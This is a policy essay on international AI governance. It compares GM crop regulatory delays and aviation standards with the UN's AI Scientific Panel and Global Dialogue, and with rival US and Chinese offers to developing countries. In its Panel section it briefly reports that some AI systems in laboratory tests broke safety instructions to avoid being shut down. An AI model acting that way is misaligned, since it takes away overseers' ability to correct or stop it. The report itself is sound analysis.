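Wesseler and colleagues estimated the cost of delaying insect-resistant cowpea and maize and a disease-resistant cooking banana. They assumed that farmers would adopt each crop gradually, until it reached 40 percent of the market after 20 years. They added the gains to farmers and consumers to the value of reducing stunting (poor growth in children caused by poor food or health), which they set at $1,000 per stunted child.

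| Country and crop | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, cowpea | $2 million | $17–20 million |
| Niger, cowpea | $15 million | $124–126 million |
| Nigeria, cowpea | $33–47 million | $279–392 million |
| Kenya, maize | $22–50 million | $184–419 million |
| Uganda, banana | $57–97 million | $479–819 million |

The ranges reflect two ways of estimating the effect of extra food on stunting. Estimates of deaths are much less certain. Delaying the cowpea by one year would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths in Nigeria, depending on the method and how quickly farmers adopt the crop.

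Uganda has the largest losses in the table and the weakest evidence of delay. Wesseler and colleagues say it could have introduced a banana resistant to one leaf disease in 2007, but field trials of that banana only began that year, and they could not find out what happened to it afterward. Researchers did not expect a second banana, which resists bacterial wilt, to be ready until 2020. Some of the years Wesseler and colleagues count as delay may therefore have been years of research.

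The same problem affects a more recent estimate for Kenya, whose government banned GM imports in 2012 over health concerns. Officials treated the ban as covering cultivation too, and opponents went to court when the government lifted it in 2022. *Genetically modified crops in Kenya* (Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues, 2024) estimates that five years' delay cost $157 million. Maize accounts for $67 million of this and cotton for $1.2 million. The remaining $89 million or so comes from a disease-resistant potato that Kenyan scientists were still developing. The organizations behind the report also promote GM crops. The maize figure, about $13 million a year, looks reasonable because Wesseler and colleagues estimated a one-year cost of $19 million before counting any benefit to children's growth.

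These sums matter to very poor farmers but are modest for a whole country. Even the full $157 million is about 60 cents per Kenyan per year.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the most famous case of a delayed GM crop. Scientists modified it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). The paper estimates that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade of delay. It assumes that the rice could have been available from 2002, and uses an earlier study's pessimistic figures for the health benefits.

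They also worked out how afraid the Indian government would have to be for the delay to make sense. Suppose it can release the rice now, and get the full net benefit minus whatever harm it fears, or wait for better information. Waiting pays off later, and only if the fears turn out to be wrong. The feared harm that makes the two choices equally good is

G = N × [1 − qh / (m + h)]

where N is the net benefit, q is the chance that the fears are wrong, h is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and m is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. Wesseler and Zilberman set q at one half, h at 0.1 (an answer in ten years, on average) and m at about 0.03. The bracket then comes to 0.61. With a net benefit of $2.76 billion, the government must have acted as if it feared at least $1.7 billion of harm. They treat this as a measure of the opposition's power.

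That conclusion assumes the rice was ready, which critics dispute. In *Disembedding grain* (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover studied the Philippines, where the leading breeding work was under way. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, they found that the rice had done poorly in test plots and that nobody had yet submitted it for approval. Breeders were struggling to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. The plot that activists destroyed in 2013 was a small one among many. Stone also doubted that badly undernourished children could convert the beta-carotene into vitamin A, and pointed out that the Philippines had sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

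Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators approve one particular insertion of the genes at a time, developers bred a single insertion into local varieties when they might have tried many at once and kept the best. Wesseler and Zilberman also argued that other remedies had not solved vitamin A deficiency in South Asia and Africa, and would be expensive.

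The point about breeding is plausible, and it means that regulation can hinder a crop's development long before anyone applies for approval. But it doesn't justify counting deaths from 2002, a date based on a breeder's hopeful forecast. The 1.4 million figure is best understood as what India would have gained if everything had gone to plan.

A clearer case of legal delay came later, from a national court. Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, which appealed. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), and farmers still could not plant the crop.

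Most of the bans and delays in these cases were also national decisions, so local governance does not guarantee quick adoption. International bodies did add to the confusion, though, and even non-binding advice can slow a cautious government. Wesseler and colleagues complain that organizations such as the UN urged African governments to use biotechnology against malnutrition while also warning them about its environmental risks.

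### How common standards help airlines

Aviation is Guterres's best example. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognize each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if the issuing country meets minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Without this system, Kenya Airways might have to satisfy a separate set of inspectors in every country it served.

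ICAO audits governments but cannot ground an airline, so governments with large aviation markets enforce its standards. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans. Kenya passed the American check in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying to New York the following year. The Philippines failed in 2008 and regained its rating in 2014, so for six years Philippine Airlines could not expand in the United States, one of its most important markets.

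Compliance is expensive for a poor country. The country needs an aviation law, a competent regulator and enough trained inspectors, whom airlines can often hire away with better pay. The cost is much the same whether the country has two airlines or twenty, which is why several small Caribbean states share a regulator. A well-run airline can also lose routes because its government regulates poorly. Airlines from poorer countries still gain from the system, because without it, rich countries would probably judge them by whatever standards they liked.

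### When international rules slow adoption and when they speed it

Rules are most likely to slow a technology when nobody may use it without permission and officials can put off the decision indefinitely, as was the case with GM crops in much of Africa. A minister who approves a harmful crop gets the blame, but farmers who never received a better seed may not know what they missed. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, opponents benefit from raising new doubts just before a decision, because waiting seems to do little harm when an answer seems close.

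The order of the steps matters too. Hansen and Wingender describe how Bolivia and Colombia let developers run field trials and risk assessments at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required one after the other, and its attempt to approve GM crops failed.

Rules speed the adoption of a technology when foreign buyers or governments would otherwise refuse it and a single test can satisfy all of them. Airlines have such a test, and inspections did something similar for India's reactors. The Cartagena Protocol provides no equivalent for modified crops. If Kenya approves a maize variety, its neighbors can still assess the same seed from scratch, and Europe can still refuse the grain.

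AI starts from a different position, because people in most countries can already use it without prior approval. A scientific report or an annual dialogue would not change that, although the report's writers would need to avoid mixed messages like those about GM crops. A global licensing agency would change it, and would risk repeating the history of GM crops unless it had firm deadlines and every country accepted its approvals.

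For ordinary AI products, aviation is the more useful model. If countries accepted a single certificate for, say, software that reads X-rays, a small developer would not have to pay for compliance in each country. But aviation regulators have a good idea of what makes aircraft crash, whereas scientists, Bengio told the Security Council, still do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and do no harm. Until tests of AI improve, foreign hospitals would have little reason to trust the certificate.

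Frontier AI has more in common with nuclear technology, because few organizations can build either, the equipment is expensive, and harm from an accident or attack could cross borders.

The losses from waiting must also be weighed against the harm that waiting might prevent. The delays to GM crops look so wasteful partly because the feared damage to human health never appeared, but the fear of nuclear weapons was well founded. Using Wesseler and Zilberman's numbers, a government should wait if the harm it fears is more than about three fifths of the expected benefit. Nobody could reasonably fear that much harm from a crop-advice app, but they might from a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

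## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so if international bodies already exercised centralized control over AI, there should be some sign of it there. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote, although the United States could have asked for one.

### What the two bodies may do

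The UN General Assembly gave them these terms:

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize and analyze existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups |
| Who chooses | The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting |
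| Output | One report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Money | Existing UN staff and voluntary donations | The same |

No more than two Panel members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Neither body can inspect a laboratory, demand documents from a company, license a model or fine anyone, and nothing they produce binds a state. The Assembly "encourages" governments to donate and UN agencies to take the two bodies' work into account. It "requires" only that candidates for the Panel disclose their conflicts of interest.

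Skeptics have more reason to worry about two later paragraphs. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first promised both bodies, where the Assembly may also decide whether the bodies continue. They could therefore gain a larger role or be shut down within about two years of their first meetings.

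### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helps manage a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote.

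This time the United States had insisted on a recorded vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, cited sovereignty in registering a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an AP story in Broadband Breakfast, also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

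Her list of core missions left out development, which the UN Charter includes and which most members want the UN to pursue with AI. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, cited development as the reason for international frameworks. The words "regulate" and "dictate" also fit poorly with the terms the Assembly had set.

The complaint about transparency is fairer. Three UN offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly then voted on 40 names as a single list. Britain backed the Panel but urged its members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

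### What the Panel found

The Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March and released its report on July 1. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, and called it "the minimum we all agree on" (United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*).

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological weapons, but lists the size of that danger among the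 questions science cannot yet settle.

They treat development as more than a problem of access. People gain from AI only when a clinic, school or firm builds it into its work, which takes skills, good data and money. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. Language is another obstacle. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This complicates Kratsios's advice in New Delhi to adopt the best available technology, because the best model in English may be dangerous in a Tigrinya-speaking clinic, and somebody has to test it there first.

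Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems much more thinly. There is little support for this in the table of contents of the Panel's report. Of its eight main findings, four are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries and what everyone else lacks. Two are about testing and controlling advanced systems, and two are about disinformation and human rights. In the longer chapter that follows, security and the environment share three of 18 pages, the same space as economics and uses such as health and farming. Risk was more prominent at the launch, where two of Ressa's three headlines were that progress is not slowing and that control is not guaranteed.

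### How independent and how neutral

At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's job and would politicize its work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

The Panel's report gives no instructions, but it leans toward more governance and a larger UN role. The members call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. They write that bodies like the UN can play a "critical role" in coordinating global standards, that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund may help poorer countries, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. UN agencies also supplied the Panel's secretariat, rapporteurs and drafting staff. The editors and drafters answered to the Panel on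 substance, but a skeptic could still reasonably suspect that UN employees helped make the case for the UN.

The Panel's funding came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on a technology fortune. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or declarations of its members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture, and propose itemized disclosure, a standing conflict-of-interest committee and pooled funding. The objection to the Panel "as currently constituted" would have been much harder to dismiss if an American official had proposed the same reforms in February.

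### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on July 6 and 7, 2026. Guterres told the delegates that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written suggestions in the consultations beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

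According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, Guterres used his opening speech to call for "common baselines for frontier systems", a pledge by companies to test any product that children can reach, human decisions in courts and hospitals, and full disclosure of data centers' energy and water use. He also said that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure the year before.

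The organizers divided the thematic discussions into four clusters:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic and cultural implications
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

If the four clusters count equally, development took up roughly three eighths of the thematic agenda. It filled all of the second cluster and perhaps half of the first, which also covered subjects such as culture and language. Catastrophic risk belonged mainly in the third cluster, alongside everyday matters such as reliability and testing. If it took half of that cluster, it had an eighth of the agenda, and it could hardly have had more than a quarter. The plenary sessions would tilt the balance further toward development. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) schedules three hours on the first day for "harnessing the benefits of AI for all"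 and one hour for the Panel's report.

Session titles are an imperfect guide to what was discussed, because a minister can talk about anything in any session, and Guterres began with three warnings. But the outcome supports the same conclusion as the titles. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Neither catastrophic risk nor frontier AI is on the list. In February, five months before the Dialogue met, Kratsios complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" around it, but people who worry about loss of control have better grounds than he does to complain about what it produced.

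### What the participants asked for

In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU representative says that the political debate on AI is "outpacing the empirical one", and that governments are making large decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He asks for an independent scientific baseline to prevent a "race to the bottom", and says there will be "no adoption without trust in the technology". Kratsios had also named lack of trust as an obstacle to adoption. The EU did not ask for a treaty, and proposed little firmer than sharing information and preparing for cross-border trouble.

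The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its seven requests include national control over training data, money for infrastructure, open-source models, and a real part in setting standards and safety tests. Another is for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country can write rules to suit its own conditions, which is close to what Kratsios meant by local governance. But the South Centre also wants the sharing of knowledge and technology to be "mandated", for the sake of development rather than out of fear of catastrophe. This would burden American companies more than anything the EU requested.

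In its *Oral Statement* (2026), the digital rights group Access Now said that AI is "supercharging" the surveillance of protesters and journalists, and called for binding human rights standards for surveillance technology and AI. Lovelace had raised a similar worry about authoritarian regimes and "controlled surveillance societies", but she concluded that international bodies should have no authority over AI, while Access Now concluded that they need more. Access Now also argued that people need "agency" as well as access, in response to companies that offer poorer countries cheap tools but no say in how they work. The Global South Alliance, made up of civil society groups, had taken a position between the two in its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), calling for agreed "red lines" marking unacceptable uses of AI.

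The United States did attend. Brookings reports that it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" uses of AI.

### Whether advice turns into regulation

Climate policy is the obvious precedent for an advisory body that leads to binding rules. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and adopted binding emissions targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, nine years after creating the panel. Some supporters of the AI bodies want to move faster. Camelli and de Mooij want their proposed Roadmap to take governments "from fragmentation to execution", and Guterres's common baselines for frontier systems would be rules of some kind, even if voluntary.

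But the IPCC regulates nothing. Governments negotiated the treaties, and a government that disliked them could stay out. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so it was never bound by the targets, and it has twice decided to leave the later Paris Agreement. The precedent shows that scientific advice can help create demand for binding rules, but it gives little reason to think a powerful country would lose the ability to refuse them.

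A treaty on AI is not close either. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

Poorer countries have less freedom to ignore advice than the United States does. Suppose the Panel publishes a list of good safety practices, and a development bank then lends for AI projects only in countries that follow it. A country such as Zambia would have to follow a nominally voluntary list to get a loan. The bank would be responsible for that condition and could as easily use a list from the OECD or an American agency, but the Panel's name would make the condition easier to defend. This is a more realistic danger than a UN inspectorate. The Panel could reduce it by saying how confident it is in each finding and which countries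 the evidence comes from.

The charge of bureaucracy also has some merit. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same issues. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes UN agencies fighting over mandates as donations shrink (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). In the week of the Dialogue, Geneva also hosted the ITU's AI summit, a forum on the information society and the first meeting of a new AI commission of about 44 leaders and executives. A country with three diplomats in the city can't follow all these meetings. The duplication wastes small delegations' time, though it doesn't stop anyone in their countries from using AI.

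### Whether 193 members can keep up

Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, said at the ITU summit that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". When governments do agree, they tend to settle on very little, and CSIS describes the resolution that set up the two bodies as a "minimum common denominator" outcome. The Panel's figures run only to May 2026, which Ressa admitted "already feels like a while ago". Its first full report is due in 2027.

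The Panel was still quick for such a body. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. Governments do neither for the AI Panel, which is why 40 people could finish a report in six weeks. That speed meant less checking, and Oweke notes that the Panel's shorter briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

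The charges of slowness and centralized control also don't fit together well. A forum that can hardly agree on a page of text can't run the world's AI industry. It also can't hold AI back the way slow committees held back genetically modified crops in much of Africa, because nobody needs its permission. Its slowness is a problem mainly for people who want it to prevent something, and they have reason to look for faster arrangements among the few countries that build frontier models.

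### Chinese influence

China uses UN forums to shape technology to its advantage, mostly in technical committees that few people follow. In March 2025 the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most chatbots. According to Stokel-Walker, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn such work into a global testing system. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, lamented that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

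A benchmark can favor one side without anybody noticing. If it tests a model on arithmetic and medical knowledge but never on political questions, a censored model can look as good as an uncensored one. ITU standards are voluntary, but a government with few engineers may copy them into its purchasing rules.

The Panel is a much less promising tool for Beijing. It has two Chinese members and two Americans, the most the resolution allows from any one country. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. He also recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed giving them any. The richer countries largely won. Lovelace's warning about authoritarian regimes would therefore apply better to the IPCC, where every government can argue over the summary, than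 to the Panel she was voting against.

Staying away from the Dialogue is a poor response in any case. CSIS argued in 2025 that by rejecting it, the United States adds to a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The ITU's recent history suggests that the United States can win when it competes. A Chinese official led the agency until the end of 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him after beating a Russian candidate.

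### Coordination on "real-world harms"

American officials have left room for narrower cooperation. On June 1, 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also described a discussion about working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He spoke of "the identification of real-world harms that are worthy of coordination" and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*).

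Most of the Panel's work is identifying harms. Its report covers all three of Helberg's subjects to some degree, and it cites an estimate that people have used AI to make sexual images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South. A group of American allies might never collect that figure, because few of those countries would belong to it. Helberg's phrase also seems to exclude dangers that have not yet materialized. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

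Allies have a clear advantage in work on cyberattacks, which needs a small group whose members trust each other. No government will describe an unrepaired flaw in its power grid to 192 others. Sharing public evidence about deepfakes carries no such risk, and the United States could contribute it to the Panel without giving the UN authority over any American company.

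## American and Chinese offers to developing countries

A poorer country that wants more AI than it can build has to get it from abroad, and in 2026 the United States and China competed to supply it. Neither country's offer goes through the UN, so the two offers are a fair test of whether developing countries are freer, and develop faster, when no global body governs AI.

### What holds AI use back

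The two governments agree that the AI gap between developed and developing countries is a problem. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that developing countries are "falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point". Microsoft estimates, partly from data on its own products, that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap had grown by almost a percentage point in six months.

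The difference in computing power is far larger. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory that lists 4,438 data centers in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. Counting buildings probably understates the gap, because the largest American sites use more electricity than all of Malawi.

People can still use AI in countries with few data centers. A nurse in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia if she has a phone, a signal, and money for data. Her more basic problem may be charging the phone, since about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Local data centers matter more for control, because a government without them must rely on foreign companies to keep its services running. A country can therefore catch up in its use of AI while remaining just as dependent on those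 companies. Much of the disagreement about the American and Chinese offers comes from some people caring more about access to AI and others caring more about control over it.

AI funding is even more concentrated than computing. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to figures Cai and Guan take from Stanford University's AI Index. The Chinese figure leaves out substantial state funding, but few poorer countries have much private or state funding for AI.

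Skills are harder to compare across countries. Cai and Guan include researchers, technical staff in government and the general spread of AI skills among the foundations a country needs. They also include the ability to regulate, such as a data protection law and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under supervision. On this view, poorer countries suffer both from too little regulatory capacity at home and from rules made elsewhere. Cai and Guan name the EU's AI Act and American controls on chip exports as outside pressures that these countries must adapt to.

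None of these figures isolates the effect of regulation. That would require something like Hansen and Wingender's before-and-after comparison for modified crops. There is little to compare for AI so far, because few poor countries have binding AI laws and chatbots arrived before the laws did. The simple correlation between regulation and AI use doesn't support the American argument. In Microsoft's figures, about 44 percent of working-age people in France and 42 percent in Spain used generative AI, against 28 percent in the United States, although both European countries apply the EU's privacy law and its AI Act. They differ from the United States in many other ways, so this is weak evidence too.

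The privacy law provides some firmer evidence that regulation can reduce supply. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. A poor country considering a similar law should take an effect that large seriously, although the estimate concerns a binding law in a rich region.

### The American offer

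President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages, or "stacks", of chips, data-center equipment, models, security and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad. The White House says that a country using the American stack can build on it and keep sensitive data within its borders. This is true, but a 2018 American law can require American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it overseas.

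The administration added several programs when Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that country buys. This should appeal to India, which has such companies, but it offers less to Malawi.

The U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps comes closer to meeting the needs of the poorest countries. It is part of the Peace Corps, the American government's overseas volunteer service, and will send people with technical skills to help public services use AI. Many AI projects fail at the stage of connecting the software to a clinic's records and training the staff. Peace Corps volunteers usually stay for about two years, so the clinic also needs someone who can take over.

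The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption. The Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the State Department and the Small Business Administration also have new financing programs. The White House gave no sums in its announcement. Some of this money is support for American exporters, since the Export-Import Bank exists to help foreigners buy American goods and the Small Business Administration serves American firms. But a loan that can be spent only on American equipment may still be useful to a health ministry that can't borrow cheaply elsewhere, provided it needs that equipment.

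The administration also unveiled a statement of principles, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, in Washington on June 25, 2026, at the second summit of Pax Silica, its coalition for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, wider access to computing power, and easier cross-border flows of venture capital. They also agreed to explore exporting AI packages together.

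Helberg, the under secretary of state, introduced the idea of "innovation sovereignty", which he contrasted with "digital sovereignty", by which he meant trying to build every layer of the technology at home. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said the real measure of sovereignty is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

Helberg is right that self-sufficiency is a poor goal. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories for its best chips and on a Dutch company for the machines that make them, and a small country that built everything itself would end up with expensive and inferior AI. But his alternative is a strange measure for countries that mostly want to use AI in schools and clinics, since a country like Malawi has almost no sovereignty to lose by that standard. It also leaves out such a country's biggest worry, whether it can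 keep using a system after the supplier changes its mind about providing it.

At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in China's new organization. But the Pax Silica AI declaration, in which 35 governments make a promise about how they will regulate AI, is itself a voluntary form of global AI governance. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

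Poorer countries have a modest place in the Pax Silica coalition. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members, including India, the Philippines, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, but no African country. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean calls the coalition the best-placed grouping of its kind but acknowledges criticism that it is nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States.

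### The Chinese offer

China's leader, Xi Jinping, made three promises for the next five years at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He said China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries. It would also help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, and develop centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

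If China divided the training places equally among the 134 developing countries in the main UN bloc, each would get only seven or eight a year. That could still make a difference to a government with few AI specialists, depending on whether a place means a degree course or a week of lectures. MAZU has a more obvious use, since a day's warning of a cyclone saves lives and countries can act on it without a technology industry.

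China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it on July 16. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance, and reports that Guterres attended the ceremony. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The RCC is a communications body for post-Soviet states, six of which signed the agreement.

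Africa is much better represented in WAICO than in the American coalition. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African countries among the first signatories, along with Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A Chinese spokesman was still talking about making it a functioning body.

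It is unclear how much say Togo will have in the organization. The ministry's account covers the organization's aims and where it will be based, but not its voting rules, budget or any powers over members. Togo would have much more say if each member had a vote than if the host paid for everything and chose the staff.

China's main economic planning agency published an action plan on AI cooperation, with eight initiatives on subjects such as data, computing capacity and rules, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

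China's most useful contribution may be the "open-weight" models that several Chinese companies release, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A university in Nairobi can adapt such a model to Swahili without paying the developer or asking permission, and nobody can switch off the university's copy. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, though, and the downloaded model reflects the developer's choices about politically sensitive subjects.

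In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of reactions to the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees open models as a chance for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". She thinks WAICO is more attractive than most Chinese attempts to found technology bodies, which have seldom been very successful. But she said in July that she would wait for a broader range of countries to join before believing in it. In the same collection, Johanna Costigan doubts China's promise to respect other cultures. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

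In the same speech in which he offered training and weather warnings, Xi said that governments must refine their measures to "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. Developing countries that accept his offer therefore don't have to choose between development and concern about risk. But they may have to accept China's idea of control, which also covers political content.

### The draft letter of August 2026

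Kazakhstan tried to accept both offers. It joined Pax Silica in June, bringing large reserves of critical minerals, and signed the WAICO agreement in July. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, that would make accepting both impossible. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the June declaration.

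The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They urged governments to "choose deliberately" and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first.

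The penalty was exclusion from the coalition. Reuters did not report any threat to cut a country off from American chips or models. A government that had signed only the declaration would lose little, because its signature was mainly symbolic. Full members of Pax Silica have more to lose, because they get access to shared investment opportunities.

A coalition can reasonably set conditions for its members. If they will coordinate export controls and plan mineral supplies, the United States has some reason to worry about a member that is also helping its rival set standards. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's promise that every country could chart its own AI destiny, because Kazakhstan's decision to join WAICO was the kind he said belonged to national governments.

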